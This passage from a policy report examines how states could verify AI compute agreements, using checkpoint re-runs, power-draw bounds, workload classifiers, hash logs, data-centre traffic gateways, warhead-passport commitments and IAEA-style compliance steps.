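B could also check A's claims by repeating some of the work. During training, developers regularly save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints. A would give the checkpoints, code and data to a secure facility. B would pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and rerun the training from the earlier one to see whether it produces the later one. For inference, B would pick some of the declared questions and see whether the declared model gives the declared answers.

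Sampling works well against widespread fabrication. Suppose A divides a training run into 1,000 segments and fakes 5% of them. If B re-runs 60 at random, the chance of missing every fake is less than 5%. But if the record has just one false join between otherwise genuine pieces, the same 60 checks would find it only 6% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore also want every segment to undergo tests that need little computation. B could also require A to start training from random numbers and present the training data in a random order, which makes it much harder to construct a false history afterwards. The random order doesn't help when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

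Repeating honest work can also fail to give exactly the same results, because different chips round numbers differently and even the same chip can vary from run to run. B needs to allow for that variation without allowing so much that a forgery could pass. Early experiments suggest that the random variation is small compared with the signs of cheating, but there have been few of them, and Baker and colleagues do not know which combination of tests would rule out every forgery.

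### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running the work requires a place where B can compute with A's secrets but cannot remove them. One solution is for B to supply and guard the computers while A controls everything and everyone that leaves the room. A might allow only a result of "pass" or "fail" to leave.

Harack and colleagues propose a larger scheme based on a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together. Hardware in A's data centre first produces short commitments to all the data in its computations. These commitments fix the data without revealing it. Later, A sends the full data to the neutral site, where a computer confirms that it matches the commitments. The computer then runs B's tests, which can stay secret from A, and releases only the results. A and B inspect the equipment at both sites beforehand and monitor it from then on.

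The commitments could come from confidential computing in the AI chips or from new devices in the network. The network devices would do only one task, so they wouldn't need to match the speed or complexity of an AI chip. Their makers could use older manufacturing methods that both sides can supervise, and both sides could test the finished devices together. Harack and colleagues think such hardware might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. They are more cautious about the whole network scheme, whose cost and difficulty at scale are unknown.

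A device that stores the traffic itself can keep only a sample, because a link between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual chips are faster still, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced and proprietary hardware in the data centre. Baker and colleagues say that showing from such logs that a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem, even with a good sample.

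The government that hosts the neutral site could seize it in a crisis, which may worry other governments. Harack and colleagues treat the site's location as a political choice that could determine whether states accept the agreement.

### Do the joules add up?

Re-running samples can show that A's declared work is real. To check whether the chips did anything else, B could calculate how much energy the declared work needs and see whether a power meter recorded more. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work such a meter could miss.

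The energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data, the chip's voltage and where the data sits in memory. Across the formats and data in the experiment, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Even if B knows that the declared work used one common format, the range is still 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A meter reading that fits an honest run with high energy use per operation therefore also fits a run that used less energy per operation but included undeclared work.

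Two things limit the extra work. It has to fit within the uncertainty about energy, and there has to be room for it on the chip. If the declared work takes up a fraction *h* of the chip's capacity, the most that B has to allow for is the smaller of these two amounts:

- energy: *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26
- room: (1 − *h*) × 2

In the energy limit, 0.51 picojoules is the least energy a hidden operation used in the tests, and 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses when idle. The room limit includes a factor of 2 because the hidden work could use a format that runs twice as fast. As *h* increases, the energy limit rises and the room limit falls until both equal 1.16 at *h* = 0.42. In the worst case, then, the meter could miss 1.16 times as much work as the chip can do in the declared format at full speed over the whole period.

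A real cheat would probably manage less, because a single run may not be able to reach all the extremes at once. When Kimpson and colleagues tried to hide work while matching the energy use of an honest run, they managed up to 0.41. The true worst case under these conditions therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, so power readings are weak evidence on their own.

Re-running the declared work narrows the range, because B can measure how much energy that work needs. The bound falls to 0.34 if B's test chips use nearly the same energy as A's and B knows the clock speed of A's chips. B has no practical way to learn the clock speed today, and without it the bound stays near 1. The bound drops to 0.059 if B also assumes that the hidden work uses at least as much energy as two pieces of a real language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and that the chip stays warm throughout.

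If these fractions applied to A's whole site, with its earlier capacity of 2 × 10^19 operations per second, hidden work would reach the 10^26 limit in about 170 days at 0.34 and about 2.7 years at 0.059. The lower fraction might be good enough for an agreement that the parties revise every year or two. But nobody has yet worked out the bound for a site where many chips share power supplies and cooling, and A can distribute the work among them as it likes.

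The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran, which the meter cannot confirm. Re-running samples of the work checks this assumption. The meter makes that check more reliable, because A has less spare capacity for producing forgeries if B knows roughly how much computing A did.

### Recognising work by its electrical pattern

A sensor can also record how a chip's electricity use changes from moment to moment, and the pattern differs between training and inference. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether software could still tell the two apart when an operator tried to disguise training. Three experiments have since done so.

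In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. They made 1,404 recordings on nine types of chip, covering training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort recordings, recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them, producing 20 families of disguise.

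The harder test checked whether the classifier could recognise a family left out of its training examples. It averaged 92%, but detection fell below 90% for five of the families and to 43% for the worst. That average is probably the better guide to performance under a real agreement, since a state that wants to cheat will not supply examples in advance.

The readings come from software under the operator's control, so a state could fake them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that secure hardware prevents this, so the check still depends on trusting the chip.

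Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem with a sensor clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, which took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and their classifier was 97% accurate on models it had not been trained on. In another 680 recordings, they disguised the training workloads in four ways. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of the disguised workloads, even when it had not been trained on any examples of that disguise.

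The fourth method was the same general type of disguise that had brought Rahman and Tajdari's classifier down to 43%. In this experiment, detection ranged from 48% to 88%, and an additional rule raised it to at least 98%. The faster external sensor seems to help, although the two experiments used different chips and recordings. The researchers wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the 98% is weaker evidence of how well they would detect a new one. The four methods slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full training of the same model.

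### Learning only what the state has declared

A classifier needs examples of the work it is looking for. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that uses examples of the permitted work instead. Inspectors record the supply current of A's own chip while it does that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm whenever the current differs from those recordings. To avoid an alarm, A would have to make disguised training resemble the particular work it declared, which is harder than making it look like something other than training.

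Kimpson tested a monitor on one H200 GPU, using a small language model with 168 million parameters and 23.4 hours of electrical current readings. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor examined five seconds at a time and raised an alarm when three out of five successive readings looked wrong. On the test day, Kimpson hid training in the declared inference, in episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

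There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Only about 28 minutes were inference. There were no false alarms in that time, but it is too short to rule out a rate of up to about six an hour. The test day also included no separate recordings of prompt reading.

The monitor depends heavily on the reference recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt reading out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which inspectors would quickly notice. Other errors gave no warning. One part of the reference trains the monitor to recognise permitted work, and another sets the alarm level. When only the second part included idle recordings, the alarm level rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and never raised an alarm on the declared work. Inspectors could make that mistake without anyone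 cheating.

A state could also cause a silent failure deliberately by running training while the inspectors make their recordings. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and make them over several days, since a monitor using a reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days. Inspectors should also run known training from time to time to check that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the monitor that failed because of the idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of such training. The test could still miss a partly corrupted monitor, which can flag undisguised training but fail to flag training that is carefully disguised.

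An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the chip was running undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it cannot distinguish a breach from a harmless change that A forgot to report.

Kimpson also tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on the new recordings. One labelled all the prompt reading as training, while the other mislabelled only 2.4% of it but completely missed one of the disguised training runs. The recording equipment differed, so these results aren't a fair comparison of the methods, but they do show that a classifier that is highly accurate in one laboratory may not be as accurate in another.

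### From one chip to 50,000

The largest machine in these three experiments had eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of their training runs on several chips, but a large training run uses thousands of chips in many racks, and each chip might do only part of a step and then wait for the others. A site may also serve dozens of models to a changing mix of customers. Kimpson's method would need a reference for every kind of declared work, and Kimpson did not test how quickly the number of references would grow.

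B would also have to choose between detail and cost. A sensor on every chip would mean 50,000 devices for both sides to inspect and protect, and a false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one chip may produce too many alarms across 50,000. One sensor per rack would be cheaper, but it would combine the work of many chips into a single signal, and none of the three experiments tested whether a small hidden job would still be detectable.

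So far, the only evidence for a whole building comes from the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues mentioned above. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of power readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small tests, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. These results suggest that scale may even help B, because a large training run has a strong common rhythm and lasts for weeks. But the power readings came from a mathematical model, and the researchers themselves chose the size of the power fluctuations caused by inference. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector.

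If the agreement let A train one approved model, B would need to re-run samples of the approved work and account for the rest of the computing, as well as detect training. Baker and colleagues propose running pilot programmes, then having expert attackers try to defeat the equipment, before anyone mass-produces it. A useful pilot would put an approved run and a hidden one on the same working cluster and test whether inspectors could find the hidden one.

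## How can evidence be recorded so that nobody can change it later?

Suppose that a meter at A's data centre raises an alarm in March and the two states argue about it in November. A may claim that B has since edited the reading, and B may suspect that A has rewritten its records of what the chips were doing. Nobody can stop the owner of a computer file from changing it, but cryptography can ensure that others can detect the change without reading the file.

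### Hashes and commitments

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, an American standard, produces a hash of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, for example, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if B gives A the hash of its meter reading in March and the reading itself in November, A can hash the reading and compare the result with the hash from March. If they match, B has not changed the reading since March.

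A hash conceals a long, unpredictable file well, but not a short one. Suppose A wants to commit to its chip count now and reveal it next year. If A publishes the hash of "50,000", B can hash every number up to a million within seconds and see which one matches. A can prevent this by using a hash commitment, which means adding a long random number to the count before hashing and keeping that number secret until the reveal.

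*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) defines two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, which means B cannot work out the chip count from it, and binding, which means A cannot later claim to have committed to a different count. To open the commitment, A gives B the count and the random number, and B hashes them together to check whether the result matches the commitment.

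### Hash trees

A data centre produces millions of records. A could publish one hash of them all, but it would then have to hand over every record to prove anything about one of them. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, solves this problem. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, a technical specification for public logs, give an example with seven entries, which looks like this in simplified form:

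```
              root
            /      \
          K          L
        /   \      /   \
       G     H    I     7
      / \   / \  / \
     1   2 3   4 5   6
```

The numbers stand for the hashes of the seven entries. Each letter is the hash of the two items below it, and the root is the hash of K and L. A change to any entry therefore changes the root.

Suppose B already holds the root and A wants to prove that entry 4 belongs to the tree. A sends entry 4, hash 3, G and L. B hashes the entry, combines the result with hash 3 to get H, combines G and H to get K, and combines K and L. If the final result equals the root, entry 4 was in the tree. This is called an inclusion proof, and it reveals none of the other six entries. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a tree with 65 million entries needs at most 26 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

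### Append-only logs

An append-only log is a hash tree that grows as the operator adds entries on the right. The operator regularly signs a statement of the log's current size and root, so it cannot later deny having published that root.

Suppose B saved the signed root, K, when the log had four entries. Now that the log has seven entries, the operator sends B the hash L. B combines K with L and gets the new root. If the operator had changed, removed or reordered any of the first four entries, B's saved K would no longer produce the new root. This is a consistency proof, and it shows that the operator has only added to the log. Other sizes can take more hashes, but a log with a billion entries never needs more than 31.

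The operator can still delete an entry from its own disks, but a reader who saved an earlier root can detect the deletion.

### When readers see different logs

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing B one that contains B's complaint against A and showing a third state, C, one that omits it. Entries are only ever added to each log, so B and C could check every proof without noticing anything wrong. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but leave the remedy outside their specification, so users have to trust each log's operator not to keep two versions.

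*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this trick a split view. It also describes rollback, in which the operator presents an old but genuine version of the log that lacks an unwelcome later entry. The usual way to catch either trick is to involve someone besides the operator. If B and C compare their signed roots and the roots differ for logs of the same size, the operator's own signatures prove a fault. B and C have to make the comparison over a channel that the operator does not control.

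Shiina and colleagues put a log of the data that leaves an AI service inside secure hardware that its operator cannot tamper with. An operator could still run two such logs, each of which would pass inspection, so their system also ties the AI service to the key of one log. To use such a system, rival states would have to agree on whose chips to trust.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of these tools is Certificate Transparency, the public record of website certificates. A certificate is a signed file that a website uses to prove its identity to a browser. Certification authorities issue these files, and any authority can issue one for any site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and forged a certificate for Google's sites. *A next-generation Certificate Transparency log built on Cloudflare Workers* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that they used it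 to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. A team at Google responded in 2013 by developing the public logs, which held more than 17 billion certificates by April 2025.

An authority submits each new certificate to the logs and receives signed receipts. Many browsers reject a certificate that lacks receipts from at least two logs, so authorities have a strong reason to take part. Independent monitors continuously download the logs, check that nobody has altered old entries, and look for certificates that a website's owner never requested.

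#### The Symantec case

On 14 September 2015, Symantec, then a major certification authority, prepared a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google found the certificate in two logs, one run by another company. Symantec investigated and admitted that it had issued 23 test certificates without the site owners' knowledge.

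That was far too low. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes how Google found several more suspicious certificates in a few minutes, using only the logs. Google passed them to other companies that decide which authorities to trust, so that those companies could check the evidence themselves. Symantec then did another audit and found 164 more certificates covering 76 sites, plus 2,458 for site names that nobody had ever registered. Google required an outside audit and told Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, or users of Google's products might see warnings.

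Outsiders could use the logs to check Symantec's account without relying on Symantec or Google. But at that time Chrome required logging only for the class of certificates with stricter identity checks. Sleevi thought that logging the others might have exposed the problem sooner. Google could also impose its own penalty because it controlled the browser, while the keeper of an AI treaty's log would have no comparable power over a state.

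#### What can go wrong

Somebody also has to check the log. From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare sells a service that monitors for unauthorized certificates, but its own alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had too many certificates to review by hand. Outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone misused them, and calls the discovery lucky because most software that connects to the service does not require certificates to be logged.

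Accidental errors are also a problem, because an append-only log preserves them. In June 2021, a single bit flipped in a log called Yeti 2022, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, and changed the hash of one entry among more than 65 million. Andrew Ayer, whose monitor detected the error, explains in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that the operator had already signed a root containing the wrong hash. The operator could have repaired the log only by finding a certificate that produced that hash, which nobody knows how to do. Google's Chrome team retired the log (O'Brien, 2021, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*). Websites kept working because their certificates also had receipts from other logs.

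In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log's useful life. Four of the 16 involved inconsistent signed roots, which a split view would also produce. All four came from mistakes, such as reusing a live log's key for a test. Rival states could take such a mistake for forgery. It would be sensible to put every entry in several separately run logs and to agree beforehand on how to investigate when one fails.

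In the older logs, a receipt is only a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Six of the failures in Ayer's count were broken promises of this kind. Newer logs add the certificate first and then issue the receipt. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, would close its older logs by the end of February 2026 and write only to the newer type. A state filing a complaint would want the newer kind of receipt, which would show that its complaint was already in the log.

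### Hashing all the traffic of a data centre

The fingerprinting devices mentioned earlier would apply these tools to AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway connected to every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A secret computation is of little use to A unless the results can leave the building. If the gateway hashes everything that goes in or out, A cannot invent a different account of that traffic later. The proposal focuses on data centres that run language models for customers.

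#### How the gateway works

The gateway sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. A processor supplied by B reads the traffic, hashes it in groups of packets, and sends the hashes to B over a separate optical fibre. Since B's processor can read the messages of A's customers, A has to be sure that only hashes get out. A passive splitter on the fibre gives A a copy of everything B receives. A knows the original traffic, so it can calculate the hashes itself and compare them with the copy.

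B's processor could still try to signal by sending some hashes slightly early or late, so the hashes pass through one of A's devices, which evens out their timing. A second splitter lets B confirm that this device has not changed any hashes. Neither state has to trust the other's processors, because each can monitor their output.

The hashes cover the contents of packets but not their headers, so A could also cheat by hiding information in header details such as port numbers. When the data centre opens a connection, it can choose from about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice could carry nearly 15 bits. The gateway therefore replaces such details with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

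If either state picked the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so the two states generate them together. Each state's device commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway uses a combination of the two. The commitments prevent the device that reveals second from changing its number after seeing the first.

#### Demanding the data

B now holds a long list of hashes that it cannot read, and A must keep the data used to compute them. B can pick any hash at any time and challenge A to explain it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave a 120-token answer and then a 70-token answer, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. A sends both questions and both answers to a secure facility like those in the previous section. The facility runs the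 model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. A matching hash supports A's account of that traffic.

As with the re-run training segments, a random sample is enough. If a fraction *p* of A's records is false, a random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

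If 0.1% of the records are false and B makes 3,200 checks, B has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, since 0.999^3,200 is about 0.04. Raising that chance to 99% takes about 4,600 checks. These numbers don't depend on the total number of records, so a site with ten times as much traffic needs no more checks if the same percentage of its records is false.

But a small percentage of a large site's traffic can be a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. A one-terabyte file, large enough to hold a big model, is less than a millionth of that. If A smuggled the file out in one piece under a false description, 3,200 random checks spread over the year would have only about a 0.25% chance of finding it. B would need about 3.8 million checks for a 95% chance. These figures are close to a worst case,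 because the estimate assumes very wasteful packaging of the traffic, and B could concentrate on records that look suspicious. Still, the parties should base the number of checks on the smallest transfer that matters to them.

#### Remaining leaks and costs

B has to tolerate small differences when it re-runs a model, so A could use those differences to hide data inside genuine answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel can carry about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, if a site is fully busy and A controls every answer, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. The best remedy is to make the model's answers exactly repeatable, which some recent software can do on identical hardware.

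The commitments are also weaker if each hash covers too little text. A language model has a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, B could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and read A's traffic from a lookup table. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess up to about seven tokens of ordinary text within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together.

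Storing the outgoing data for a year would cost A about €22.5 million at the upper estimate, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The agreement would also have to specify what happens if A cannot answer a challenge. The cause may be a failed disk, but the hashes are useless if A can always give that excuse.

Nobody had built the complete gateway when the proposal appeared in June 2026, although most of its parts are in use elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Even with the gateway, inspectors would need to physically check for hidden radios, unlisted cables and signals sent through the power line.

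### A passport for every nuclear warhead

Perry and Zhukov use commitments to track objects instead of traffic. Under past treaties, the United States and Russia mostly counted missiles and bombers, which are easier to see than warheads. Shorter-range nuclear weapons have largely gone unverified, and the US government estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 warheads for them. Neither country wants to tell the other where its warheads are.

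In one design, the state that owns a warhead keeps a confidential "passport" for it. Whenever someone moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead, the owner adds an entry with the time, place, operation, staff involved and certain parts. The owner combines each item in the entry with a separate random number and builds a small hash tree from the results. It sends the other state only the root of that tree, called the commitment.

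Each entry also contains the root of the warhead's previous entry. If Russia altered an old entry, it would no longer match the root stored in the next entry or the commitment that Washington already held. An outsider can't tell which commitments belong to the same warhead, so can't even work out how many warheads there are.

From time to time, each state can challenge some of the other's commitments. Suppose the United States services a warhead at its Pantex plant in Texas. Russia receives a commitment when the work begins and another when it ends. Later, Russia asks for the place, the operation and the previous root from the second entry, and the United States provides them along with an inclusion proof. Russia now knows that the work was maintenance at Pantex and that the two entries concern the same warhead, but it still does not know the warhead's other details.

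#### Proving compliance without showing the data

Russia also wants to know that the entries it has not opened follow the treaty. Perry and Zhukov use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, someone wants to convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball are different. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who could not tell the balls apart would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. So after 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ, without learning which one is red.

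The warhead system uses a type of proof that fits in a single message. The two states first translate the treaty's rules into a large set of equations. The rules might require that each entry be later than the one before, that a journey take a reasonable time, and that dismantling happen only at certain sites. The owner's computer then uses the old and new entries to produce a proof that they satisfy every equation. The other state can check the proof without seeing either entry.

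This kind of proof depends on shared numbers that the two states generate at the start from secret values. Anyone who kept those values could forge proofs, so neither state could safely let the other generate the numbers alone.

Real events do not always fit the rules. In one of the paper's examples, a Russian train carrying a warhead is supposed to arrive in 72 to 80 hours, but a blizzard delays it by a day. Russia cannot produce a valid proof that the journey followed the rules, so it marks the entry as an exception, proves that it has done so, and reveals its explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or refer the matter to a joint commission.

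#### Two hash standards

Each government might suspect that the other's hash function contains a secret weakness. Perry and Zhukov therefore apply two functions to all data, the American SHA-256 and the Russian GOST R 34.11-94, and join the results end to end:

H(*x*) = H_US(*x*) followed by H_RU(*x*)

To replace an entry unnoticed, a cheat would need a false entry that matches the original under both functions, so the record remains binding as long as one of them is sound. Secrecy depends on both functions, because the other state sees both halves of the commitment and a leak from either would weaken it.

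The double hash also makes proofs slow to produce. In tests on a rented server, preparing and generating one took about 37 minutes, although checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. That delay is tolerable for warheads. The receiving state would have to store only about 22 gigabytes for 10,000 entries a day over 30 years.

An international chip registry could use the same structure, with an entry whenever an owner installs, moves or scraps a chip. Recording one event for each of the 50,000 chips in A's data centre would take one such server about three and a half years, or 100 servers 13 days. Perry and Zhukov note that newer hash functions designed for zero-knowledge proofs would need over 100 times fewer equations, but the two governments would then have to accept a function that is neither side's national standard.

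### An unaltered record can still be false

None of these tools can show whether an entry was true when someone made it. If B doctors a satellite photograph on Monday and commits to it on Tuesday, the commitment will prove only that B has not changed the photograph since Tuesday. The proof can still pass when Russia enters the wrong location for a warhead, provided that location fits the rules and the previous entry.

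Perry and Zhukov rely on the databases that the American and Russian militaries already use to manage their warheads. They argue that both states have good reason to keep these databases accurate, because a military that loses track of its warheads risks theft or accidents, and foreign intelligence might expose falsified records. The argument is fairly convincing for the warheads in the database, but weaker for a small secret stock, which a state could track separately without falsifying the main database.

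Early commitments make lying harder because A has to decide what to declare before it knows what B will discover. Suppose A commits to a false list of its chips in January. If a defector brings out the real list in June, A cannot secretly change its declaration to match. But B still needs evidence from outside the log, such as the defector's list, to show that the declaration was false.

Copying the log to many holders who vote on new entries would not solve the problem either, since they could all store the same false declaration. Proofs about the log's contents also cannot reveal what A never entered. For example, a warhead without a passport produces no commitments to challenge, and a data centre without a gateway produces no hashes.

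## When does a suspicious reading become a recorded violation?

Suppose state A declares a site with 100,000 AI chips and says it will use them only for inference. From noon on 3 March to noon on 5 March, state B's sensors on 2,000 of the chips show a pattern that looks like training. B asks for an explanation, and A replies that its engineers were doing maintenance. An append-only log can preserve the readings and the reply, but it cannot establish whether A broke the agreement.

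At the speed per chip used earlier, 2,000 chips could perform about 1.4 × 10^23 operations in two days. That is 0.14% of the 10^26 limit in the first example, but it could be more than enough to adapt an existing model. Any amount of training would violate an inference-only declaration.

### From alarm to finding

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with ambiguous evidence like this for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, called safeguards, to verify that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them. Its safeguards glossary distinguishes a suspicious reading from a violation, and an AI agreement could adopt most of that scheme.

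| Step | Closest term or act in nuclear safeguards | What the step requires | A's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Discrepancy | Something does not match the state's records or reports | Sensors flag 2,000 chips |
| Query | Implementation issue, which needs clarification or follow-up | The Verifier thinks the mismatch is worth pursuing and asks about it | B asks what the chips were doing |
| Unresolved anomaly | Anomaly | The state's answer does not explain the mismatch, or the state withholds access | A says "maintenance" but supplies no records |
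| Alleged breach | Report to the IAEA's Board of Governors | Someone names the rule and submits the evidence | Not reached |
| Non-compliance finding | Non-compliance | An authorised body considers the evidence and the reply, and decides | Not reached |

Real cases sometimes skip steps. The IAEA treats a discrepancy as a possible anomaly straight away if it involves a "significant quantity" of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which might be enough to make a bomb. Even then, the state first gets a chance to explain, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department. The parties to an AI agreement would need a similar threshold for undeclared computing.

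An anomaly can also consist entirely of missing information. The IAEA's examples include refusing access, tampering with equipment and leaving a question unresolved after follow-up. In January 2026 the agency told Iran that, without declarations and access, it would be unable to rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (IAEA, 2026). That is different from concluding that Iran had diverted it. A violation record needs a status for such cases, or its keeper will have to either clear or condemn a state on too little evidence.

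Only the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is made up of member states, can find a country in non-compliance. Inspectors and other staff prepare the evidence, and they sometimes avoid the word "non-compliance". The agency raised its concerns with Iran in September 2002. Staff reports in 2003 described a "failure to meet its obligations" and left the board to decide whether this was non-compliance. The board found that it was in September 2005, and decided in February 2006 to report the case to the UN Security Council.

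North Korea's case moved faster. In autumn 1992 the IAEA asked the country to explain inconsistencies. Its later refusal of a special inspection was much easier to establish than the purpose of a secret programme, and the IAEA's board then found it non-compliant on 1 April 1993.

By 2020 the board had considered eight cases. UNIDIR counts four that the board judged non-compliant and sent to the Security Council for action. The board reported Romania and Libya to the council for information only, because they had taken corrective measures. Romania had itself disclosed secret experiments by its previous government. The board considered Egypt's and South Korea's breaches serious but did not report them to the council.

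The last step is also less clearly defined than the table suggests. The IAEA's statute says that the board "shall" report non-compliance, while the model safeguards agreement says that it "may". *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) is a whole paper on what "diversion" and "non-compliance" mean. An AI agreement should settle this wording before a case arises.

It would also need shorter deadlines. The IAEA usually has 60 days after an inspection to send the state a preliminary statement of the results, and the hidden training run in the first example finished in 58 days.

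### Why alarms cannot go straight into the record

The monitor that Kimpson tested on a single chip raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour:

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400

That makes about 545,000 alarms over the two days in March. If each of the 2,000 suspicious chips raised one long alarm, only about one alarm in 270 would concern them. A record that included every alarm would be almost entirely wrong, and because nobody can delete entries from an append-only log, A could never clear its name completely. The raw readings belong in a separate technical log, which would also stop B from keeping only the readings that suit it.

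The true number could be much lower or higher, since the rate comes from a single alarm on a chip that was idle most of the time. But even a rate a hundred times lower would produce 114 false alarms an hour.

#### Pooling readings

One remedy is to wait for several readings to agree. Kimpson's monitor already requires three suspicious readings out of five. While the chip was generating text, 0.6% of single readings were wrongly flagged as suspicious. These errors are not independent, because each reading covers five seconds and a new one starts every second, so one brief disturbance can spoil several in a row. If they were independent, three or more readings out of five would be wrong only about twice in a million. Kimpson tried rules from two out of three to five out of five, and every rule caught all 188 hidden training episodes in the experiment.

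B could also pool readings across chips. Suppose it divides the site into 50 groups of 2,000 chips and reacts only when at least 20 chips in one group start an alarm within the same minute. At the measured rate, a group would average about four false alarms a minute. If chips raised false alarms independently, some group on the site would reach 20 in a minute about once in nine years. Training that started on all 2,000 chips in a group at the same time would reach the threshold almost immediately.

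With this threshold, B would miss smaller breaches. A could start training on five chips in every group, 250 in all, with only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing the threshold. Those chips would need more than 30 years to reach 10^26 operations, so B might accept that risk. A could also avoid passing the threshold by starting a large run a few chips at a time, unless B counted the alarms still active as well as the new ones. Errors on different chips are also not always independent. A software update could change the behaviour of all 100,000 chips at once and set off alarms in every group.

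#### Repeating the test and sending people

A second check adds very little if it depends on the same faulty reference recording as the first, so it should rely on different evidence, such as re-running a sample of the work that A declared for those chips. Suppose this check dismisses 99% of false alarms but also 10% of the real breaches that the sensors caught. It would cut false alarms from 11,400 an hour to 114, but B would miss those breaches.

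People can ask questions that an instrument cannot, but they are slow. If each of the 11,400 alarms took ten minutes to examine, B would need 1,900 people working at all times. After pooling, a small team might be enough. Visits take longer still. Under the IAEA's extended inspection rules, inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, although two hours can be enough if they are already inspecting the same site. If B spent a day sifting alarms and then gave a day's notice, its inspectors would reach A's site just as the suspicious work ended.

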